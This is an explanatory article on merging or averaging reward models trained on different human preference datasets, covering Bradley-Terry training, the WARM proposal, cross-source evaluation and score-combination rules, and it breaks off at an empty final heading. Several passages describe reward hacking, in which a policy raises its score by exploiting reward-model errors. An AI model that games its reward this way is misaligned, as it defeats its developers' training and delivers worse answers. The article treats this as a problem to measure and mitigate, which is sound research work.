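# Combining reward models trained on different preference datasets

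## Reward models and the proposal to merge them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models need one because human judges could not grade every answer that a language model writes during training. They train the reward model on preference data, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better.

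Those records differ in who produced them and when. One dataset may come from contractors in one country, another from users of a chat service, and another from the same contractors two years later. The people, group or period behind a dataset are its preference source. To get one reward model from several sources, developers usually join the datasets and train once. In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind suggested instead training a reward model on each source and then merging the finished networks.

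### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a language model then learns from the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to the procedure.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,a)$ for the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

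$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training turns this around, starting from the choices and looking for scores that would make them likely. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

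$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer the person chose and $y^-$ the one they passed over. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. Each label for the higher-scoring answer pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability), and each label against it pushes the gap down with a force of 0.73. If 73 people in 100 choose that answer, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result: training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they line up with the win rates in the data.

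The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. It generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers can also use the reward model without training the policy, through best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

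The reward model is an estimate, and a poor one for answers unlike those in its training data. Labellers in a hurry may favour length, bullet points or politeness. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. This is reward hacking (or overoptimisation), in which the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), which proposes merging reward models, describes how quality usually improves at first, then falls even though the policy achieves high rewards.

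Developers hold this back by charging the policy for moving away from its starting point. The measure of that movement is the KL divergence. Take each answer the trained policy writes, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. By the approximation that Ramé and colleagues use, picking the best of 8 answers gives about 1.2, and picking the best of 1,000 about 5.9. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy $\pi$ is then trying to maximise

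$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}).$$

A high $\beta$ keeps the policy out of regions where the reward model is unreliable, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

### Noise, coverage and conflict

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 people chose the first answer. All 100 might prefer it on reflection, with 27 having misread the question, or 73 might firmly prefer it and 27 just as firmly prefer the other. The reward model learns the same reward gap of 1 in both cases, because the loss depends on the labels and not on the reasons for them. Asking the 27 again would distinguish the cases, but a dataset with one label per comparison and no record of who gave it can't.

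The misreadings are labelling noise, caused by fatigue, misunderstanding and weak incentives. If they are random, they largely average out over enough labels, but habits that labellers share, such as a preference for long answers, do not. It is hard to say how common either is in practice. Ramé and colleagues quote a 72.6% rate of agreement between labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, but that figure reflects both errors and real differences of opinion. (It is close to the 73% above only by coincidence. Two people who each independently pick the favourite 73% of the time agree only about 61% of the time.)

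The 27 who meant it are a case of conflict, in which two sources prefer opposite answers in the same comparison and neither has made a mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives the example of risky requests, where some annotators value a strict refusal and others prefer an answer that steers the user somewhere helpful. More labels measure this split more exactly but don't settle it.

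Datasets can also differ in what they cover. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. These included 10,000 pairs that people had annotated for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and 40,000 pairs spanning general questions, science and engineering, code, and several languages. A comparison of two coding answers need not conflict with a comparison of two answers in another language, so the sources complement each other.

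Much of the literature does not distinguish noise from conflict. Ramé and colleagues, for example, list the heterogeneity of human opinions among the causes of label noise, alongside fatigue and misunderstanding. This does little harm in a paper about making one reward model robust. It matters more when someone proposes to merge models from different groups, because errors should be removed, and few would say the same of a minority's considered view. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *PrefMoE*, a study of simulated robot control, where they distinguish disagreement across annotators from inconsistency within one annotator. They object that a single reward model has to average incompatible signals.

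Datasets from two populations can conflict because the groups currently want different things, and both groups have a claim on the result. Datasets from one population at two periods can conflict because people have changed their minds, in which case the older preference may no longer count. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that preferences drift during labelling as well as after it, and that they depend on context and framing, so even a single dataset can contain preferences from before and after a change. A difference between old and new labels doesn't prove that preferences have drifted, because developers often collect new comparisons when the policy has changed and now writes answers unlike those in the old reward model's training data. People may still want the same things, in which case the two batches differ in coverage.

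### Ways to combine the sources

Pooling joins the datasets and trains one reward model on all of them. Score averaging trains one reward model per source, runs them all on each answer and averages the scores. Weight averaging also trains one model per source but averages their parameters, so only one model has to be run. A developer can also keep the models separate and choose one for each user.

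Pooling the datasets is common practice, and it is sensible when they differ mainly in coverage. *RightDiff* (2026) trained its reward model on about 109,000 pairs from four collections, two of which contain mathematics and code. It had a large language model judge every pair and kept only those where the judgment matched the original label. This filter removes errors, but presumably also sincere preferences that differ from the model's judgments.

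Adding more preference datasets does not always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gathered nearly all the popular open preference datasets and trained one reward model on each, then another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 points on the paper's evaluations, while a model trained on just one of the datasets scored slightly higher, at 69.4. It is unclear from this result whether noise, conflict or duplication was the cause.

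### What Ramé and colleagues proposed

*WARM* (weight averaged reward models) trains several reward models from a shared pre-trained model and averages their weights. In a few sentences of the discussion section, Ramé and colleagues propose "a straightforward extension" that combines reward models trained on different datasets, for example from "different (clusters of) labelers". They think the added diversity might improve the merged model. They also write that by combining the models in unequal shares, "we could learn a set of personalized policies", and that because weight averaging limits forgetting, the method "could seamlessly support iterative and evolving preferences".

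In symbols, if $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the weights of reward models from two clusters of labellers, the merged model has the weights

$$\phi = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_1 + \lambda\,\phi_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is the weight on the second cluster's model. A value of 0.5 weights the clusters equally, while a user whose tastes are close to the first cluster's might get 0.2. For preferences that change over time, $\phi_1$ would be last year's model and $\phi_2$ this year's.

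Every reward model in *WARM* learned from the same dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, so the experiments did not test merging across datasets. The models differed only in things like the order of the data, the training settings and the checkpoint they started from. One language model, prompted to imitate human judgement, produced the labels. In some runs the researchers swapped a quarter of the labels to see how averaging copes with errors, but they did not test conflict between sources. Tests on successive rounds of preference data came later.

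The case for the extension therefore rests on the reasons given for it, which vary in strength. The practical ones are the strongest. Each reward model trains independently, so the runs can go in parallel on separate machines. Two organisations that aren't allowed to share their labels could each train their own model and exchange only the weights. Both advantages follow from how weight averaging works, provided everyone starts from the same pre-trained model, but neither is evidence that the merged model is good. Ramé and colleagues add that averaging would protect privacy further, because merged models memorise less of their training data. They are extrapolating from weaker memorisation of wrong labels in a shared dataset, and the paper they cite on forgetting through merging wasn't about private preferences.

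The argument for personalisation is by analogy with *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, which interpolates policies rather than reward models. The researchers trained one policy per reward model and then mixed the policies' weights. In one experiment, one reward model scored news summaries for completeness and another for factuality, and varying the mixing coefficient between the two policies produced a range of compromises. These compromises were about as good as those from training a new policy on each weighted mix of the two rewards, slightly worse on news and slightly better on Reddit posts. However, the reward models represented different criteria and training procedures, not different groups of people.

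*Rewarded soups* trains one policy per reward model, after which the policies can be mixed in any proportion with almost no further compute. If the reward models are merged instead, each new mixing coefficient requires training a new policy, which the earlier method was meant to avoid. Best-of-N sampling would avoid this training, but it would require generating N answers for every request.

The argument about forgetting is also an analogy, and a weaker one. Forgetting here means that a network gets worse at what it could already do when it trains on new data. In *Weight Averaging*, one of the two papers cited for the argument, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022) trained a speech recogniser on American English, then Dutch, Swedish, Polish and Russian in turn. After ordinary training on the whole sequence, it got 59.4% of American English words wrong, up from 17.3% at the start. When they averaged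 the old and new weights after each language, in proportions that counted every language equally, it got 21.2% wrong. But averaging made it worse at the newest language, Russian, where it got 15.5% of words wrong, against 11.0% without averaging.

The other paper, *Momentum-based Weight Interpolation of Strong Zero-Shot Models for Continual Learning* (Stojanovski, Roth and Akata, 2022), is about classifying images. Its method keeps a second copy of the network and, at every training step, moves that copy's weights a small fraction of the way toward the newly trained weights. When 100 image categories arrived ten at a time, this raised accuracy from 74.4% to 77.5%. Training on all the categories at once gave 87.2%.

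In both papers the old knowledge stays correct. American English doesn't change when the recogniser learns Russian, and a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat when new categories arrive. The old and new data differ in coverage, and the analogy seems fair for reward models that gain new subjects over time. It doesn't extend to a population that has changed its mind. If people used to like long, deferential answers and now dislike them, a merged model that retains the old preference is wrong to that extent, and the slower uptake that Vander Eeckt and Van hamme saw in Russian would be a drawback with no benefit to offset it.

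## Measuring how preference sources differ and judging a merged model

Merging reward models makes sense when their preference sources cover different subjects, but much less when the sources have opposite preferences. Before merging, developers can check which case applies by testing how well each source's reward model predicts the other sources' choices, and by asking people from different sources to judge the same answers. Repeating these tests on the merged model shows which sources gained and which lost from the merge.

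### Testing every model on every source

The developer first sets aside some comparisons from each source, keeping all comparisons for one prompt on the same side of the split, and trains one reward model per source on the rest. Each model then scores the held-out comparisons of every source. Its accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose, so guessing earns 50%. The results fill a cross-evaluation table. Here is one for two invented sources, A and B:

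| | A's held-out comparisons | B's held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on A | 75% | 68% |
| Reward model trained on B | 68% | 75% |

If A and B had the same preferences, the cross-scores would also be about 75%. At 68%, the sources share most of their preferences. At 50%, A's model would predict B's choices no better than chance, and the preferences would look unrelated. At 30%, the preferences would look opposed, because reversing every prediction of A's model would give 70% accuracy on B.

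A little algebra makes these readings more exact. Suppose the sources favour the same answer in a share $q$ of comparisons and opposite answers in the rest, and that A's model is equally accurate throughout. It matches B's label 75% of the time where the sources agree and 25% of the time where they don't, which gives

$$\text{cross-score} = 0.75\,q + 0.25\,(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5\,q.$$

A cross-score of 68% then means that the sources agree on 86% of comparisons, 50% means that they agree on half, and 30% means that they agree on 10%. Where the sources disagree, a single reward model loses a point of accuracy for B with each point it gains for A. If the highest achievable accuracy where they agree is 75%, a model that serves both equally can reach at most the average of the own-score and the cross-score. That limit is 71.5% for a cross-score of 68%, 62.5% for 50%, and 52.5% for 30%.

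A low cross-score may have a cause other than conflict between the datasets, which the analysis so far has assumed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two datasets collected at Anthropic. Crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer for one, and tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse one for the other. Reward models trained mainly on one dataset did "much worse than chance" on the other. By the algebra above, no single model should have done well on both, yet a model trained on both datasets learned both. Presumably each narrow model had learned a rule, roughly "comply" or "refuse", that fails on the other kind of request, while a model trained on both kinds can learn when each rule applies.

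Sources can complement each other in less dramatic ways. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public preference datasets. One helped most with safety and staying on topic, and the other with factual accuracy. The two together gave a better average score than either alone for every base model they tried.

### Labels on the same comparisons

If A's labellers judged only code and B's only poems, a developer can't tell from the two datasets whether the two groups would disagree about poems. A cross-score of 50% could mean that the sources differ in coverage, in which case one model might reach 75% for both, or that they conflict, in which case it could reach no more than 62.5%. To find out which, the developer needs people from both sources to judge the same pairs of answers.

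Counting disagreements between the sources isn't enough, because people within a source disagree too. Let $p_A$ be the share of A's people who prefer the first answer and $p_B$ the share of B's. Two people drawn from A agree with probability $p_A^2 + (1-p_A)^2$, and one person from each source agree with probability $p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$. Subtracting the second kind of agreement from the average of the first over the two sources leaves

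$$\text{agreement within sources} - \text{agreement between sources} = (p_A - p_B)^2.$$

If 80% of source A's labellers and 20% of source B's prefer the first answer, two people from the same source agree 68% of the time and two from different sources agree 32% of the time. If the share is 80% in both sources, both agreement rates are 68% and the difference between them is zero. Calculating this difference requires at least two labels per source on each comparison. The difference can also be above zero when the sources don't conflict, meaning that their majorities prefer the same answer. With shares of 90% and 60%, for example, both sources favour the first answer, and B's labellers may just have been less careful.

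*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures how two groups of voters differ by computing the probability that they prefer opposite models when comparing two language models. A small or evenly divided group can favour either model by chance, so this probability needs an error margin. The data the paper analyses include HUMAINE, a collection of 174,000 votes that records each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation.

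Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is probably the most useful recent dataset for single answers. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and keeps each person's labels separate. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The median labeller made 67 comparisons, enough to look for clusters of people that don't follow national borders.

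The researchers also found that conflict can stay hidden when the answers being compared are too similar. Someone who is grieving might want an answer that draws on their faith, or a secular one. If the language model offers only secular answers, believers and non-believers will choose among them in much the same way. This lack of variety seems to be common. Across 21 language models, an average of only 15% of sets of four answers to everyday prompts, produced by ordinary sampling, included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. A cross-score near 75% is therefore reassuring only if the answers differed in the ways that people disagree about.

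Developers can test their measurements on data known to contain conflict. In *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 13,000 queries as a practitioner in each of four fields, including business and academia, and labelled each field's own answer as the one that field prefers. The business and academic sources therefore disagree by construction whenever their answers to the same query are compared. The data don't measure how often real groups conflict, but a method that misses the disagreement here is unlikely to detect it elsewhere.

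### How far people agree

An accuracy of 75% may look mediocre and still be close to the best possible. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, a perfect model picks that answer and misses one label in five. Two people agree less often than that, 68% of the time, so the common belief that a reward model cannot beat the agreement rate between labellers is wrong. If labellers drawn from one population agree at rate $a$, the best attainable accuracy against single labels lies between

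$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

For the 2022 figure of 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, the range is 73% to 84%. The upper end applies when labellers split in the same proportion on every comparison, and the lower end when they are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

More recent figures vary a lot. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reports agreement close to 80% among human annotators on 300 samples, which would put the ceiling between 80% and 89%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, the overall figure could be off by ten points, and a switch to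 "about the same" counted as a change. Measuring preference drift still requires a baseline like this, because if this year's labels matched last year's on 68% of repeated comparisons, that would not by itself show that anyone's preferences had drifted.

Published agreement also depends on which labels and comparisons a dataset's creators discarded. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for their 40,476 comparisons. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more.) They collected three to five labels per comparison on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, kept all the labels in two other datasets and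 got 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

HelpSteer3's filter can mislead later users of the data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) took HelpSteer3 comparisons on which the other labellers all favoured the same answer and checked how often the remaining labeller agreed. This happened 96% of the time when the others' preference was mild and 100% of the time when it was stronger. But the filter would already have dropped any comparison in which a labeller opposed two firm preferences, because that labeller would be more than two points away from at least one of them. The 100% is therefore a result of the filter and is little evidence of how often people agree.

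A filter of this kind often removes conflicting preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, labellers' choices diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to vague prompts and to taste, especially in how long an answer should be. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. Standard reward models separated the two answers about as decisively as when people agreed, so their scores did not reveal the disagreement. Developers who plan to merge sources should keep the raw labels.

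The accuracy ceiling changes again if the test label is a majority vote. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, yet a language model matched the majority 72% of the time. A more suitable baseline for such labels is how often one panel member sides with the panel's majority. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs judged by five-person panels, the average is 74.1%, and a model can beat it by predicting the majority more consistently than any one designer does. For a merged model, though, a majority vote across all sources would let the largest source determine the labels.

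A reward model can stop improving before it reaches the limit set by inconsistent labels. On Anthropic's data, Oprea and Bâra found that ten text-only models all scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate chosen from rejected answers. Adding four simple features, including length and a flag for refusals, raised the best result to 0.84.

### Accuracy for each source

Suppose a merged model predicts 90% of group A's choices and 10% of group B's. If both groups supplied the same number of comparisons, its mean accuracy is 50%, the same as flipping a coin for everyone. If A supplied nine times as many, the mean is 82%, which makes the model look good even though it still gets most of B's choices wrong.

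Developers should therefore report accuracy for every source and highlight the lowest, as some experiments in federated training (where groups train a shared model without handing over their labels) already do. The simplest way is to add a row for the merged model to the cross-evaluation table, next to one for a model trained on the pooled data. Each entry can then be compared with the accuracy of the source's own model. Any model will score low on a group whose members disagree among themselves, so the drop from the source's own model is more informative than the score itself. If accuracy falls from 75% to 73% on A and from 75% to 61% on B, the mean of 67% hides the much larger drop on B.

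The source a merged model predicts least accurately is often a small one, which makes its score unreliable. An accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of eight or nine points with 100 held-out comparisons, and nearly three with 1,000. The lowest of ten such scores will be low partly by chance, so it is worth checking on fresh comparisons.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict individual annotators' judgments of text did better for people who agreed with the other annotators. The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference. This result is a correlation, but it suggests that collecting more labels from a minority may not be enough to make a model serve that minority well.

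Accuracy on each source does not determine how to trade one source off against another. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) distinguish generalising a set of preferences to new answers from aggregating preferences that differ, and argue that RLHF research has dealt almost entirely with generalisation. Held-out accuracy also measures generalisation. It can show that changing a coefficient raises accuracy by five points on source A and lowers it by five on source B, but not whether to make the change.

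### Testing the model in use

Held-out comparisons contain answers that people happened to see, so they can miss reward hacking. A merged model also has to pass tests on answers selected for their high scores.

Best-of-N selection tests reward models with less compute than reinforcement learning. Every candidate reward model picks from the same N answers, and people from each source judge the picks. For tasks with a checkable answer, a program can judge them instead. This test puts fairly little optimization pressure on the reward models. Picking the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8 from the starting policy, by the approximation that Ramé and colleagues use, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further.

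Testing at those distances means training a policy, and asking people to judge it at every stage is expensive. Researchers often replace the human judges with a larger reward model, called the gold reward model. It labels the comparisons, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and a policy trains on the smaller models' scores. At intervals during training, the researchers score the policy with both the model it trains on and the gold model, and plot the two scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Reward hacking appears as a gold score that falls while the training score keeps rising. The gold score peaks higher when the policy trains on a better reward model, and at a larger KL divergence when that model is harder to exploit. Researchers can use the same plot to track a merged model through successive rounds of updating.

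When the sources conflict, evaluation needs one gold model per source, which gives a separate curve for each. A single gold model trained on pooled labels averages out the disagreement, so it may give a respectable score to a policy that fits source A's preferences but goes against source B's. The per-source gold models are still reward models and have their own errors, so a final check with people remains necessary.

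Bai and colleagues ran a version of this test without a gold model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy with one model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training model's scores were higher. Larger reward models were more robust. But both halves came from the same labellers, so a habit the labellers shared, such as favouring long answers, would have raised both scores. Using A's model for training and B's for scoring might expose such habits, but the scores could then diverge either through reward hacking or because A and B have different preferences. Splitting each source in half as well would help to distinguish these causes.

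### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Training a policy for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to choose by benchmark score. This works reasonably well for best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to find the one good answer among four. They tested 113 reward models on it, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers on tasks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The correlation between benchmark score and task results was 0.87.

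Benchmark scores were much less closely related to the quality of trained policies. The same researchers trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low scores did produce worse policies, but the decent ones, which scored from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies of about the same quality. Some top scorers did badly because they descended from a different base model than the policy. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the ones used to train the policy. A developer who merges several sources should therefore include prompts from each in policy training.

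A reward model benchmark better predicts how well the trained policy will perform when it resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' performance, compared with less than 10% for a general multilingual benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, likewise reports that its scores correlate more closely with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

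*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 labels correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checked whether the reasoning was sound correlated at 0.95. Part of this gap may be statistical, because all the accuracies fell between 73% and 76%, and a narrow range tends to lower correlation. But a developer choosing between a merged model and a pooled one often faces a similarly narrow range, and a lead of a point or two in accuracy is little evidence of which will train the better policy. The reasoning check can't be applied to the reward models described so far, because they return only a number.

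## Averaging the scores of reward models

Score averaging runs every source's reward model on each answer, puts the scores on a common scale and takes a weighted mean. With models A and B and a coefficient $\lambda$ on B, the combined score is

$$R(x,y) = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde r_A(x,y) + \lambda\,\tilde r_B(x,y),$$

where the tilde marks a rescaled score.

The main drawback of averaging is that every model has to be held in memory and score every answer, so memory use and computation grow in proportion to the number of models, as Ramé and colleagues point out. Five models of 7 billion parameters take up as much memory as one of 35 billion, which might well be more accurate than the five. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces memory use and computation by giving one network three small output layers, each producing its own score. Policies trained this way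 reached gold scores similar to those of policies trained with three separate models. But the three scores come from largely the same network, so organisations that want to train their models separately can't use this method.

Developers can average the scores of models with different architectures, even though they can't average those models' weights. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, averaged the scores of models built on two different vision-language models. Adding a third model, trained only on text, raised the average result on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. Developers can also see where the models disagree. If A's model scores an answer at 3 and B's scores it at −3, the separate scores show that the average of 0 doesn't mean everyone is indifferent.

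### Putting the scores on a common scale

Suppose two models score the same three answers, and their preferences are exactly opposed:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Raw average | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Model A, standardised | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Model B, standardised | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standardised average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

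The third answer, which B scores highest, has the highest raw average, although the two models nominally have equal weight. B's scores are spread eight times as widely as A's, so the raw average gives the same ranking as a standardised average with a weight of 8/9 on B.

Standardising a model's scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers, does this separately for each prompt and each model. The system must therefore generate all the candidates for a prompt before it can standardise any of their scores. This is not a problem for best-of-N sampling, or for reinforcement learning algorithms that draw a group of answers to each prompt.

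Developers of image generators have recently run into the same problem. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry preference score with a checklist whose items score 0 or 1. In a plain weighted sum, the component with the largest variance dominated, which made the weights extremely hard to tune. The paper solved this with *GDPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that standardises each reward before adding them. GRPO, the algorithm that GDPO modifies, standardises only the total, so the reward with the larger variance still dominates. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while training on both with GDPO improved both.

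But standardising also discards information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's gap of 1 between the first and third answers predicts that 73% of A's people prefer the first. B's gap of 8 predicts that 99.97% of B's people prefer the third. If both predictions are right, A's people are divided and B's are almost unanimous, but the three-way tie doesn't reflect this. Standardising within each prompt can also magnify trivial differences. Scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 become 1, 0 and −1, just like scores of 10, 0 and −10.

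Raw gaps aren't fully reliable either, since a model that has overfitted its training data may predict a 99.97% win rate when the true rate is 80%. A compromise is to divide all of a model's scores by one constant, chosen on held-out comparisons from its own source so that predicted and actual win rates match. A gap of 1 then implies about the same win rate for every model, and wide gaps stay wide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also calibrate each model on separate data before averaging. They warn that replacing scores with ranks is not enough to make the models comparable.

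Even a well-calibrated gap measures how many people agree but not how much they care. If B's people have a slight but unanimous preference and A's people are split over something that matters a lot to them, calibrated averaging favours B. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that the Bradley-Terry model learns which answer people prefer but not by how much.

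### Offsets and why the minimum is fragile

Preference comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt, so two reward models may have different zero points, and the difference can vary between prompts.

The mean is immune to this. Suppose A scores two answers (2, 0) and B scores them (0, 1). The means are 1 and 0.5, so the first answer wins. Adding 5 to both of B's scores raises both means by 2.5, and the first answer still wins. The minimum is not immune:

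| | Scores from A | Scores from B | Minimum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Tie |
| 5 added to B | 2, 0 | 5, 6 | 2, 0 | First answer |
| 5 added to A | 7, 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Second answer |

All three rows represent the same preferences. With a large enough offset, the minimum always comes from the model with the lower scores. Penalties for disagreement have the same weakness, because they count an offset as disagreement. Weighted sums are essentially the only rules whose ranking never depends on the offsets.

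There are two easy fixes. One is to subtract each model's mean score for the prompt, as standardising does. The other, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use, is to add a small term to the training loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01,$$

which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. Rescaling each model by a single constant, as in the compromise above, does not remove offsets that vary by prompt.

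### Four ways to combine the scores

Averaging the scores partly cancels the models' independent errors, but one badly wrong model can outweigh the others. If four models give a poor answer −1 and a fifth gives it 9, its mean score is 1, which is higher than that of an answer all five score at 0.5. Training a policy on the mean score will push it toward answers like the first.

Taking the minimum score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) call this method worst-case optimisation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. When the models are trained on different groups' preferences, it also stops a high score from one group's model from making up for a low score from another's. The drawback is that the lowest score determines the result even when it is wrong.

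A disagreement penalty lies between the two. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance across the models:

$$R(x,y) = \text{mean} - \lambda_{\text{pen}} \times \text{variance}.$$

The rationale for the variance penalty is that models trained on the same data should give similar scores to familiar answers, so a large variance suggests that an answer is unlike anything in the data and its scores are unreliable. This reasoning doesn't apply to models trained on data from different sources, whose scores may differ because the people who gave the preferences disagree. The penalty can even reject an answer that every model scores higher than the alternative. For example, suppose two models give one answer scores of 7 and 1, and both give another answer 0. Both models score the first answer higher, but its mean is 4 and its variance is 9, so with $\lambda_{\text{pen}} = 0.5$ its penalised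 score is $4 - 0.5 \times 9 = -0.5$, which is below the second answer's score of 0.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the penalty, designed for panels of language-model judges. It drops cases where the judges disagree and weights each judge's rating by that judge's confidence. If reward models trained on different groups' preferences were combined this way, the policy would learn nothing about the questions on which the groups differ.

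The fourth rule comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and call an answer good, according to a given model, if people would prefer it to the reference. The combined score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Each term is the log-probability that the answer beats the reference on one criterion. If the judgments on different criteria are independent given the prompt and the answer, the sum is the log-probability that the answer beats the reference on all of them. Subtracting the reference score also removes the offset.

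Their example has two answers and two criteria. The first answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each criterion, and the second with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Adding the raw scores produces an exact tie, because the second answer is good enough on one criterion to make up for being mediocre on the other. The probabilities of being good on both are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed score favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8.

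The transformation also gives diminishing returns to higher scores. With raw scores and a KL penalty of strength 1, the policy is about ten times as likely to write an answer that beats the reference 99.9% of the time as one that beats it 99% of the time, other things equal. With transformed scores, it is only 1.01 times as likely. The policy therefore gains little from raising a score into a range where the reward model is probably unreliable.

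The four rules behave quite differently when two sources directly conflict. Suppose answers vary only in formality, $t$, and A's model gives a score of $t$ while B's gives $-t$. The equally weighted mean is zero for every answer, so it favours no level of formality. The minimum, the variance penalty and the log-sigmoid sum all peak at $t = 0$, a compromise. Where that compromise lies depends on the zero points. In Wang and colleagues' method, these come from the reference answers, which therefore partly act as weights on the two models. If one model's reference score is lower, answers can exceed it more easily, and training then concentrates on raising the other model's score.

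### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

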